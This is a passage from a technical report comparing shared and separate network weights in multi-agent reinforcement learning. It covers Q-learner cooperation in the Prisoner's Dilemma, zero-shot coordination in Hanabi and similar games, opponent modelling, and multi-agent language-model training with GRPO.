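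Bell and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result for environments whose rewards or transitions depend directly on the agent's policy, as they do when the partner is a copy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises the result. Agents that learn action values in these environments can converge only to "ratifiable" policies, which still choose the best action once the environment has responded to them. Always cooperating in a single round is not ratifiable, because defecting against a cooperating copy earns a higher reward.

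The choice between individual and common rewards has large effects in practice. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of nine social dilemmas. In Coins, one of the nine, two players collect coins of two colours. A player earns 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players pick up every coin they meet, their combined return therefore averages zero. With PPO, the mean return was 39 when each player received its own reward and 164 when they received a common one. The suite's main training curves all come from agents with shared weights, and in those a common reward also usually gave higher returns.

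But a fully common reward isn't always best. In Clean Up, seven agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Returns were 0 with individual rewards and 970 with a common reward, but 1,780 when another agent's reward counted half as much as one's own. Guo and colleagues suggest that some individual reward makes it easier for agents to tell which of their actions helped.

### Cooperation from one Q-table

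In a repeated game, players can respond to earlier moves, which gives self-interested learners a reason to cooperate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues prove in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a Q-learner playing against itself can move from always defecting to a cooperative strategy.

Both players act from one Q-table. The state consists of the two actions in the previous round, with the player's own action first, so the players see the same history in opposite order. After each round, the algorithm updates only the entry that player 1 used. Player 2 therefore always acts from the latest Q-values, but its experience isn't used to update them, whereas full sharing usually pools the data from all agents.

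The learner passes through three strategies. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Last round (own action, partner's action) | Always defect | Lose-shift | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, D | D | C | C |
| C, C | D | D | C |
| C, D | D | D | D |
| D, C | D | D | D |

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats the last action after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Two players who use it cooperate indefinitely. If one of them defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

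In the experiments, each player receives 3.6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3.8, and the cooperator gets 1.8. These payoffs match the game above with $D = 0.125$ when rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0.

Win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if the discount factor is high enough. A player who defects against this strategy gains $D$ immediately, but both players then defect in the next round, which lowers the first defector's reward by 1. Defecting therefore lowers the player's discounted return if $\gamma > D$. The experiments use $\gamma = 0.6$, well above the required 0.125.

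The proof without exploration also needs suitable starting values. The table must initially favour defection everywhere, and the game must start from mutual defection. Write $Q(DD,C)$ for the value of cooperating after mutual defection, and so on. With these payoffs, the conditions become

$$5 < Q(DD,C) < 6.5 < Q(CC,C) < 9, \qquad Q(DD,D) < Q(CC,C)$$

Defecting forever is worth 5, and cooperating forever is worth 9. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 6.5 to a pair of lose-shift players. The starting values for cooperation must therefore be optimistic, meaning higher than what constant defection earns.

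### Six rounds of learning

The following run is an original calculation without exploration. It uses a learning rate of 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.1 to keep the run short. The table starts with $Q(DD,D) = 6.5$, $Q(DD,C) = 6$, $Q(CC,D) = 7.5$ and $Q(CC,C) = 7$.

| Round | Last round | Both play | Reward | Value that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DD | D | 2 | $Q(DD,D)$: 6.5 → 6.2 |
| 2 | DD | D | 2 | $Q(DD,D)$: 6.2 → 5.96 |
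| 3 | DD | C | 3.6 | $Q(DD,C)$: 6 → 7.05 |
| 4 | CC | D | 2 | $Q(CC,D)$: 7.5 → 6.87 |
| 5 | DD | C | 3.6 | $Q(DD,C)$: 7.05 → 7.43 |
| 6 | CC | C | 3.6 | $Q(CC,C)$: 7 → 7.4 |

In the first two rounds, the estimated value of defecting falls below the untested estimate for cooperating. Both players then cooperate in round 3, and the reward supports the optimistic estimate. In round 4 they defect again, because defection still has the higher estimated value after mutual cooperation, but the reward is lower than estimated. From round 5 on they cooperate every time, and $Q(CC,C)$ rises towards 9.

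Because both players use the same table, they switch actions in the same round, and neither ever cooperates alone. The learner therefore only compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, so a shared table can favour cooperation even though the update doesn't account for the partner being a copy.

It also means that the players never visit the states in which one cooperated and the other defected, so their retaliation in those states comes from the starting values. That retaliation may or may not work against an unfamiliar partner.

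Now suppose each player has its own table. Player 1 starts as before, but player 2's value for defecting after mutual defection starts at 6.9 instead of 6.5. Both players' value for defecting after a mixed round starts at 6.5. In round 3, player 1 switches to cooperating while player 2 still defects, so player 1 earns 1.8 and player 2 earns 3.8. Player 1's value for cooperating drops from 6 to 5.85, below the 5.96 for defecting, so it goes back to defecting. Player 2's value for defecting rises from 6.22 to 6.96.

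Sharing helps in this example because a small difference between separate learners is enough to make the first attempt at cooperation fail. Separate learners may still cooperate in the long run, since exploration gives them further chances.

### Exploration and separate tables

The guarantee is weaker with exploration. If the exploration rate and learning rate are small enough, the shared learner reaches either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to $1/\alpha$. Two players who use lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate only half the time.

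The simulations vary both rates, with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination. In the paper, $\varepsilon$ is the probability of taking the lower-valued action, so 0.2 corresponds to 0.4 in the usual ε-greedy rule. No run learned to cooperate at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Bertrand and colleagues attribute this to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being stable. But solving their equations for these payoffs gives a limit of about 0.26, so the strategy is still consistent with its own values at 0.2.

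Work on separate learners suggests a better explanation. Meylahn and Schafer study two players with their own Q-tables, the same one-round memory, and constant exploration and learning rates. These players never settle permanently but keep moving among the 256 possible pairs of strategies, so the relevant measure is how much time they spend on each. A pair tends to last longer when the action-value gaps that support it are large, because random updates are then less likely to change which action has the higher value.

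We can apply this idea loosely to the shared table. Always defecting has a gap of 0.2 at any exploration rate. The smallest gap that supports win-stay, lose-shift is 0.76 without exploration, but it falls below 0.2 at about $\varepsilon = 0.17$ and reaches 0.12 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Cooperation could therefore disappear before it becomes strictly unstable, because defection has become more robust.

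Meylahn and Schafer derive their boundary for cooperation from this comparison of gaps. Their simulations show that players with separate tables can also cooperate most of the time. Bertrand and colleagues cite similar evidence from 2023, in which separate learners moved between strategies but mostly played win-stay, lose-shift. Players in this game therefore don't need a shared table to cooperate, but sharing one makes it much easier to analyse how they learn to do so.

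### The same game with a deep Q-network

Bertrand and colleagues also replace the table with a small neural network with 32 hidden units and a replay buffer of a million transitions. They can't set a network's starting values directly, so they first train it against a random opponent. It then plays itself while $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01. In the five runs shown, the network switches from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

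With a Q-table, training against a random opponent would give Q-values of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state. These violate the conditions on the starting values, which require $Q(DD,C)$ to be below 6.5. Yet with a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, the updates still lead to win-stay, lose-shift in nine rounds, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

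The network's policy also changed in a different order from the table's. It began to cooperate after rounds in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation. It returned to defecting after the first kind of round only at the end. The experiment therefore supports the same outcome but does not confirm the mechanism in the proof. The exact settings are also uncertain, because the main text gives a discount factor of 0.6 and 500 iterations of initial training, while the list of settings gives 0.8 and 600. The paper includes no run with two separate networks.

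### Separate networks in Gathering and Wolfpack

In these matrix games, cooperating is a single action. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied games in which players must learn to cooperate or defect through long sequences of moves. Each of the two players had its own deep Q-network.

In Gathering, the players collect apples, which reappear after a delay. They can also fire a beam that removes a player from the game for a set time after two hits. Hitting someone earns nothing directly, but the shooter then has all the apples to itself. Leibo and colleagues counted frequent use of the beam as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward. The reward is larger if both are within that radius, so hunting together counts as cooperation.

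The experiments first varied the environment. Players in Gathering became more aggressive when apples took longer to reappear and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Wolves hunted together more often when the capture radius and the bonus for a joint capture were larger.

Leibo and colleagues then varied the learners.

| Change to both learners | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
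| Larger replay buffer | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |

Removing a rival in Gathering brings rewards later, which explains why the first row differs from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where valuing the future supports cooperation. The buffer result also goes against the concern that old data makes cooperation harder. Leibo and colleagues propose that a larger buffer gives a player more experience of the other's behaviour, which helps it dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate in Wolfpack.

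They attribute the result in the last row to the difficulty of the behaviours. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so a larger network helps with the more complex behaviour in each game.

These experiments do not test sharing directly, because the players had separate networks in every condition. The results still matter for designing such a test, because if two separate networks have the same total number of weights as one shared network, each is smaller than the shared one, and that alone could change how often the players defect.

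### One network on both sides of a competitive game

Competitive games are the extreme case of agents that share weights but not interests. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a common reward would always be zero and the players would learn nothing from it. A single network can still learn to play both sides from their individual rewards if its input indicates which side it is playing.

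In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) trained agents on the two-player Atari game Pong, using algorithms that included DQN and PPO. The agents shared all network parameters, and the network received an agent ID as input. Without the ID, nearly all the algorithms struggled because the network had no input identifying which paddle it controlled. The exception was a recurrent version of MAPPO, which could infer this from earlier observations. In two cooperative games, the ID made no noticeable difference.

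In a paper with the same title, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2022) extended the study to two more competitive games. The table shows the percentage of games each trained algorithm won against the others. DRON is a deep Q-learner that also models its opponent.

| Algorithm | Boxing | Pong | Space War |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 94 | 88 | 70 |
| DRON | 84 | 90 | 68 |
| PPO | 68 | 36 | 52 |
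| MAPPO | 64 | 40 | 66 |
| Recurrent MAPPO | 64 | 24 | 76 |

The shared DQN did very well, even against algorithms designed for several agents. Lee and colleagues suggest that sharing may have helped by training the network on both players' positions, but they did not run the same algorithms with separate networks. The win rates therefore show that a labelled shared Q-network can play competitive games well, but not that sharing is the reason. They also left all settings at their defaults, which may have suited some algorithms better than others.

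In the mixed games, agents had both allies and enemies, and no agents shared a network. In one of these games, three slow predators chase a faster prey. The DQN predators scored 3.24, and the 2021 paper concludes that they failed to cooperate because they didn't share a network. But the MAPPO predators didn't share weights either, and they scored 13.4, so lack of sharing can't be the whole explanation. MAPPO's critic, which sees all agents' observations during training, is a more likely reason for the difference.

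In the other mixed game, two allies must stay close to a target without revealing it to an adversary. The separate PPO allies scored highest, with 34.2 compared with 9.11 for MAPPO. However, each team trained and played against an adversary that used the same algorithm, and PPO's adversary was by far the weakest, so the PPO allies may have scored well only because their opponent was poor.

### Benchmarks that include both designs

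*SocialJax* comes closest to a direct comparison. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents with and without shared weights, under both individual and common rewards. They describe the two designs' convergence as "essentially identical", and the training times were almost the same. But switching between individual and common rewards changed the returns several-fold in many of the games.

This is some evidence that sharing weights by itself has little effect on cooperation, at least for PPO. But two designs can behave differently and still earn similar returns. PPO also lacks the replay buffer and changing greedy actions that could make sharing matter for a Q-learner. The suite includes VDN, but the comparison of shared and separate weights covers only PPO.

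No study yet appears to have directly compared shared and separate Q-networks in two-player social dilemmas under the same individual rewards. The electricity-market benchmark *PowerMarketJax* trains Q-networks both ways, but a market has no simple division into cooperation and defection, so it can't replace a test on a standard dilemma.

Bertrand and colleagues' deep Q-learning experiment would be a good place to start, since it needs only a second network. The two networks should have the same size and initial training, and each should learn from the same number of transitions as the shared one. If cooperation depends on both players switching together, as in the six-round example, the separate networks should reach it less often or more slowly. A further version could start the two networks with identical weights and let them diverge, which would show how much the players must differ before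 coordination breaks down.

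## Meeting partners and opponents not seen in training

Most of the experiments so far tested agents alongside the partners they had trained with, and problems arose because teammates changed during training. After training, an agent with fixed weights may still have to play with a partner from another training run or against an opponent that switches strategy mid-game.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of cooperating with a partner without having practiced together. Researchers usually measure it by comparing scores in self-play, which pairs agents from the same training run, with scores in cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs. If agents score well in self-play and badly in cross-play, they have probably learned habits that work only with their own training partners.

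### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to illustrate the problem. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they earn its payoff, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

In self-play, agents learn to pull the same one of the nine better levers and earn 1. Chance determines which one they settle on during training, so agents from different runs match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. Agents that have not trained together would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with a different payoff and both can pick it out without a shared convention.

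Other-Play removes such conventions by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Here, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Other-Play relabels the partner's policy at random during training and looks for the policy that does best on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

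$J$ is the expected return, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two agents' policies, and $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries. Suppose both agents pull the 0.9 lever with probability $p$. When both choose among the other nine, the random relabelling makes them match one time in nine, whatever their preferences. Their expected reward is therefore $0.9p^2 + (1-p)^2/9$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Over 30 runs, Other-Play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play.

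In larger games, the algorithm gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. Even if the two agents share a network, they see differently labelled versions of the same situation, so they can't use the labels as a private code.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team plays the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5 and can score up to 25 points. Each hint uses one of a limited supply of tokens and tells a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or rank. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meanings, such as which card to play next.

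Hu and colleagues used the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which Hu and Foerster (2019) presented in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. SAD combines recurrent deep Q-learning, a replay buffer and VDN, and all players share weights. Random exploration makes a player's moves harder to interpret, so during training SAD also shows teammates the action the player currently rates highest.

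Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with each of four methods, using three runs for each of four network designs. They then paired models trained with the same method. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
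| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

The plain SAD agents had learned conflicting conventions. For example, one agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

For Other-Play, Hu and colleagues reshuffled the five colours separately for each player, so that players could not agree on a special meaning for any one colour. Some conventions survived because they did not depend on which colour was named. One agent, for example, used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs, while agents with larger networks learned more varied strategies and did worse.

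Card prediction is an extra training task in which the network predicts whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. It raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards. All four methods build on the same SAD code, in which players share weights, yet the losses range from 8% to 89%. Sharing a network therefore doesn't force agents into incompatible conventions.

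Twenty members of a board-game club also each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with models that differed only in their random seed, so cooperating well with other runs of the same program doesn't guarantee cooperating well with people.

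### Separate networks lose reward too

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, provide a useful control, because each of their agents has its own network and the agents share no gradients. They trained the same pair of learners several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run. They call the resulting dependence on one's training partner joint policy correlation. If $\bar D$ is the average return of players who trained together and $\bar O$ the average return of players from different runs, the proportional loss is

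$$R_- = \frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

In the laser tag game, a player earns a reward of 1 for hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the tagged player back to a starting point. In gathering, the players collect apples and cannot tag each other. In pathfinding, each player earns a reward of 1 once both have reached their destinations. Each player sees only the area around it. The table gives the two players' combined returns and the losses calculated from them.

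| Game | Trained together | Different runs | Loss | Loss with varied training partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | None |

Lanctot and colleagues report losses of 62.5% and 8.2% for the middle map. These figures don't match the returns they print, but the pattern is the same either way. Players lose no points when tagged, so a lower combined return means fewer successful tags overall, not that one player beat the other.

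Agents that share nothing can also lose most of their reward in cross-play, so a large drop there is not evidence against shared weights. We also can't tell from these figures how much of the loss in Hanabi comes from sharing, because the game and the learning algorithm both differ. Lanctot and colleagues used Reactor, an actor-critic method with a replay buffer. They noticed similar effects with DQN but give only example videos. The type of game matters too, because the same separate learners lost almost nothing in gathering and pathfinding, where they hardly need to adjust to each other.

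The last column shows the remedy, which trains a hierarchy of ten policies for each player. The lowest policy acts at random, and each higher one learns to respond to a changing mixture of the other player's policies. The networks stayed separate, so the improvement did not come from a change in weight sharing.

Training with varied partners doesn't always help agents play with new ones. Hu and colleagues tried training a population of agents in Hanabi, along with two methods based on levels of reasoning, and none produced high cross-play scores. In the lever game, a whole population can agree on an arbitrary lever as easily as a pair can.

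### What sharing might change in cross-play

No study appears to have compared shared and separate networks in cross-play with everything else equal. The calculations below, made for this report, suggest that the result would depend on the game.

In the lever game, two agents that share a Q-table always prefer the same lever, so they only have to stay with one that gives a reward. Agents with separate tables first have to find a match, which probably takes longer. In both designs, the agents settle arbitrarily on one of the better levers, so agents from different runs match about one time in nine.

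The XOR game rewards two agents for choosing different actions. When the agents have separate policies, which agent takes which action varies between training runs. If we pair agent 1 from one run with agent 2 from another, they succeed only if both runs settled on the same assignment, so their average reward falls from 1 in self-play to 0.5 in cross-play. A shared policy without agent labels, which chooses between the two actions with equal probability, also earns 0.5 with a partner from another run.

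In the XOR game, agents with separate networks lose half their reward in cross-play and agents that share a network lose none, but both score the same with partners not seen in training. A comparison of the two designs should therefore report cross-play scores as well as losses.

The effect of sharing a network is harder to predict in Hanabi. Sharing might help players develop more elaborate codes, as it did in the prisoners' riddle, where everyone had to both send and read messages, but those codes would fail with an unfamiliar partner. Players with separate networks might develop fewer codes, but they could come to depend on fixed roles, as they do in the XOR game. Hu and Foerster released their training code, so one could test this by giving each SAD player its own network and repeating the cross-play experiment.

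### Compatible agents without known symmetries

Other-Play works only if someone can list the game's symmetries. The method in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns approximate symmetries. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found a simpler approach for policy-gradient learners, which is to strengthen the entropy bonus. This common addition to training rewards agents for keeping their actions random.

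One example is a game with two agents and three actions. Both agents earn 2 if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and both lose 2 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2. If either chooses action 3, both earn 1. Agents trained by self-play learn to match on action 1 in some runs and on action 2 in others, so when agents from different runs are paired in cross-play, their average reward is 0. Always choosing action 3 would earn 1 with any partner.

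To see how the bonus helps, suppose a partner plays actions 1 and 2 with probability $q$ each. Responding with either action earns $2q - 2q + (1-2q) = 1-2q$ on average, while action 3 always earns 1. A strong entropy bonus keeps partners close to an even split between actions 1 and 2, so agents learn to favor action 3 before a convention can form. After training, each agent always takes its most likely action.

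Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of training leads to the same joint policy from every starting point. Agents from different runs are then fully compatible. Kianercy and Galstyan similarly find that when separate softmax Q-learners explore above a critical rate, only one rest point remains.

The table shows Hanabi scores for independent PPO (IPPO). The low setting of the bonus is 0.01. The high setting is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

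| Players | Low bonus, self-play / cross-play | High bonus, self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 |

Changing one training setting can thus turn total failure with unfamiliar partners into almost perfect cooperation. Anyone comparing shared and separate networks would have to tune that setting for both.

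The bonus can also prevent agents from learning a good policy. In another example, a player sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog and can give up 8 points to show it to a partner. The partner's guess earns 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Showing the pet to a reliable partner earns 2 points overall, and quitting earns 1. With a bonus strong enough to prevent private codes, the partner guesses wrong too often during training, so the player learns to quit. Similarly, in Yokai, a recent benchmark for zero-shot coordination, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was too strong for the agents to learn effectively.

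Cross-play between runs of one program could miss problems that arise when different people implement the same method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this for Other-Play in Yokai with 11 versions of IPPO that differed in details such as the type of recurrent network and the learning-rate schedule. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so these details hardly mattered. The study did not vary weight sharing or test Q-learning.

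Other recent methods vary the environment in which agents learn. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trains agents on many different layouts. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a wider range of training partners is often not enough. They block some of the environment's states to create virtual variants, in which agents meet many kinds of imperfect partner. They report better coordination with unfamiliar partners, including people.

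### Letting partners see each other's attention

If all ten levers give the same reward, no lever stands out, and Other-Play agents choose the same one only one time in ten. Agents that have not trained together then need a way to agree during the game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, October 2026) bases its solution on joint attention, the human ability to notice what another person is looking at and focus on it too.

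The MATE method uses a network that gives more weight to some parts of an image than to others. At each step, an agent receives a map of where its partner's network focused in the previous step. An additional loss trains the agent to focus on the objects its partner will focus on next. MATE also keeps Other-Play's random relabelling and translates each map into the receiver's version of the game.

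Benintendi and colleagues first tested MATE on a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards. The players have seven steps to settle on a card before choosing. Ordinary IPPO agents succeeded every time in self-play but only 20% of the time in cross-play, which is the chance rate. Other-Play agents stayed at chance in both. MATE agents succeeded 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play. Removing the relabelling, the partner's map or the additional loss reduced MATE's cross-play success to chance.

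The advantage was smaller in two more complex tasks. In a version of level-based foraging where both agents had to collect every apple together, MATE scored 0.460 in self-play and 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.356 and 0.229 for IPPO. In OvercookedV2, a cooking task where only one agent sees the recipe, MATE did worse than IPPO with familiar partners in self-play (143.3 against 167.6) but better with unfamiliar partners in cross-play (132.2 against 104.2). The strong entropy bonus scored 125.3 in cross-play, with enough uncertainty that MATE's lead over it is not clear.

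The way agents saw the kitchen also affected their cross-play scores. Other-Play scored 116.8 when each agent's view was centred on itself, whereas an earlier study that used fixed map positions reported 47. Benintendi and colleagues found that fixed positions let agents form additional conventions about places, which relabelling the ingredients does not remove.

Both MATE agents act through one policy, so MATE is another method that improves cross-play while keeping shared weights. Unlike the other methods, it requires the agents to exchange attention maps while they play, and a person or an agent without this kind of network would be unable to provide one.

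### Opponents that switch strategy during play

An unfamiliar partner may follow conventions that an agent has never encountered. An opponent that switches between known strategies is easier to handle in one respect, because the agent may already have learned a good response to each strategy. The agent then has to recognise which strategy the opponent is currently using.

*A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems* (Hong, Su and colleagues, 2017) adds opponent modelling to DQN to handle unfamiliar partners and opponents. The agent plays soccer on a 6 by 9 grid against a rule-based opponent that either attacks or defends. It receives a reward of 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one, and a game without a goal ends after 100 steps with a reward of 0.

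The deep policy inference Q-network (DPIQN) processes images of the field in a common set of layers and then splits into two branches. One learns to predict the opponent's next action, and the other estimates the agent's own action values. The network multiplies the internal features of the prediction branch into the value branch, so what it learns about the opponent can affect the action values. The training loss combines both tasks:

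$$L = \lambda L^{Q} + L^{PI}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L^{PI}}}$$

$L^Q$ is the usual DQN loss, and $L^{PI}$ is the prediction loss, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the opponent's actual action. With five possible actions, a uniform guess gives $L^{PI} = 1.61$ and $\lambda = 0.79$. If the network gives the correct action a probability of 90%, $L^{PI}$ falls to 0.11 and $\lambda$ rises to about 3.1. Training therefore concentrates first on predicting the opponent's actions and later on learning the action values.

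The table shows average rewards over 100,000 test games. In the mixed condition, the opponent picks a mode at random for each game and keeps it until the end.

| Learner | Training opponent | Mixed | Attacking | Defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Mixed | −0.063 | −0.850 | 0.000 |
| DQN | Attacking | 0.312 | 0.658 | 0.113 |
| DQN | Defending | −0.081 | −1.000 | 0.959 |
| Recurrent DQN | Mixed | 0.028 | −0.025 | 0.168 |
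| DPIQN | Mixed | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| Recurrent DPIQN | Mixed | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

Plain DQN learned to beat either type of opponent when trained against that type alone, but failed when it had to handle both. DPIQN won nearly every game. One of the DQN figures looks wrong, because an agent that scores −0.850 against attackers and 0.000 against defenders should average about −0.43 against an even mixture, not −0.063. DPIQN is far ahead of DQN either way.

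Hong and colleagues then let the opponent change mode at random every 4 to 10 steps, which it had never done in training. DPIQN still scored 0.909, and the recurrent version 0.947. Switching modes had a larger effect with two players on each side. DPIQN's score fell from 0.761 to 0.501 when the opponents switched and to 0.645 when its rule-based teammate did.

These results show that DPIQN copes well with switching opponents, but they don't show that it does so because it predicts the opponent's actions. Hong and colleagues did not test plain DQN against switching opponents. In a separate experiment, they removed the prediction loss and kept the rest of the network. The agent learned more slowly but eventually reached the same average reward of about 0.8. The network's structure may therefore explain much of DPIQN's advantage over plain DQN.

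It is also unclear how closely DPIQN tracks the opponent's current mode. The non-recurrent version receives the last 12 images, but the opponent keeps a mode for at most 10 steps, so after the first few steps, the input always includes images from before the latest switch. The newest images may be enough to recognise the mode, or the agent may have found a way of playing that works against both modes. Comparing DPIQN's predictions just before and just after each switch would help distinguish these explanations.

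## One language model trained in several agent roles

The choice between shared and separate weights also arises when the agents are language models, as in a team where one agent writes code and another tests it. A designer can prompt one model to play every role or train a separate model for each. These systems use policy-gradient methods instead of Q-learning, so they have no action values or ε-greedy choices. The prompt serves as an agent ID because it specifies the shared model's current role.

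Most of the studies below build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO turns each attempt's reward $R$ into an advantage:

$$A = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes an attempt's tokens (words or pieces of words) more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

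### Four agents sorting numbers

In November 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published a tutorial experiment in which four agents share Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights. Running the experiment takes five hours on two GPUs and costs roughly $50, according to Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026).

The task comes from *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026). Each of four agents receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. The agents can learn one another's numbers only by sending and reading messages. Sorting four numbers is easy, but one agent has to collect them all before submitting.

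All four agents receive the same reward, which includes a penalty for generating tokens. In Jha and colleagues' version it is

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{T}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $T$ is the number of tokens the team generated, and $T_{\max}$ is its allowance. A successful team that uses half its allowance earns 0.875. Even the wordiest success earns 0.75, so a team never gains by failing cheaply. GRPO then compares whole teams, and every token from every member gets its team's advantage.

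In Hugging Face's run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 6.56% to 82.34% over 75 updates, while tokens per attempt fell by 37.4%, according to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report. A Japanese report, oaoage's *TRL* (2026), adds that the trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems and used about 8,000 tokens per attempt, down from 13,000. An untrained team given eight tries per problem solved 37.5% and used about 103,000 tokens per problem. That success rate is close to the 42% expected from eight independent tries with a 6.56% chance of success each.

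Neither report mentions a run with four separate models, and Jha and colleagues' controls don't include one. These experiments therefore show that agents sharing a model can learn to coordinate, but not that sharing helps. Sharing probably suits this task, because all four agents do the same job and separate models would each have to learn it from a quarter of the data. Jha and colleagues also give the agents new random names in every episode, so the names distinguish teammates but can't become permanent roles.

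A shared model also makes it easy to add agents, whereas a team of four separate models has no model for a fifth agent. Jha and colleagues trained with four agents and tested with up to 16. With eight agents, their method succeeded more than 20 times as often as a control that had learned by imitating successful teams, but all the methods struggled with 16.

### Individual rewards and repeated work

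Jha and colleagues trained four-agent teams whose members shared weights. After 200 updates, the teams succeeded 93% of the time with the team reward and 13% when each agent was rewarded only for getting its own list right. With individual rewards, more and more agents waited to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, and as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, sharing weights did not make the agents cooperate. Each condition had only one training run, but the gap is very large.

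In Jha and colleagues' other task, four agents search a branching set of rooms for an exit, and any of them can succeed alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as a team reward. The task also reveals a weakness of using identical agents. All of them see the doors in the same order, and those that couldn't communicate tended to start with the same door. They succeeded less often when the exit was behind the second door, and much less often when it was behind the third.

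Identical agents in the XOR game have the same problem. In this study, messages solved it by letting the agents claim different branches and report finished ones. Disabling messages lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. Separate models might have searched different branches even without messages, but the study didn't test this.

### One model for both roles, or one each

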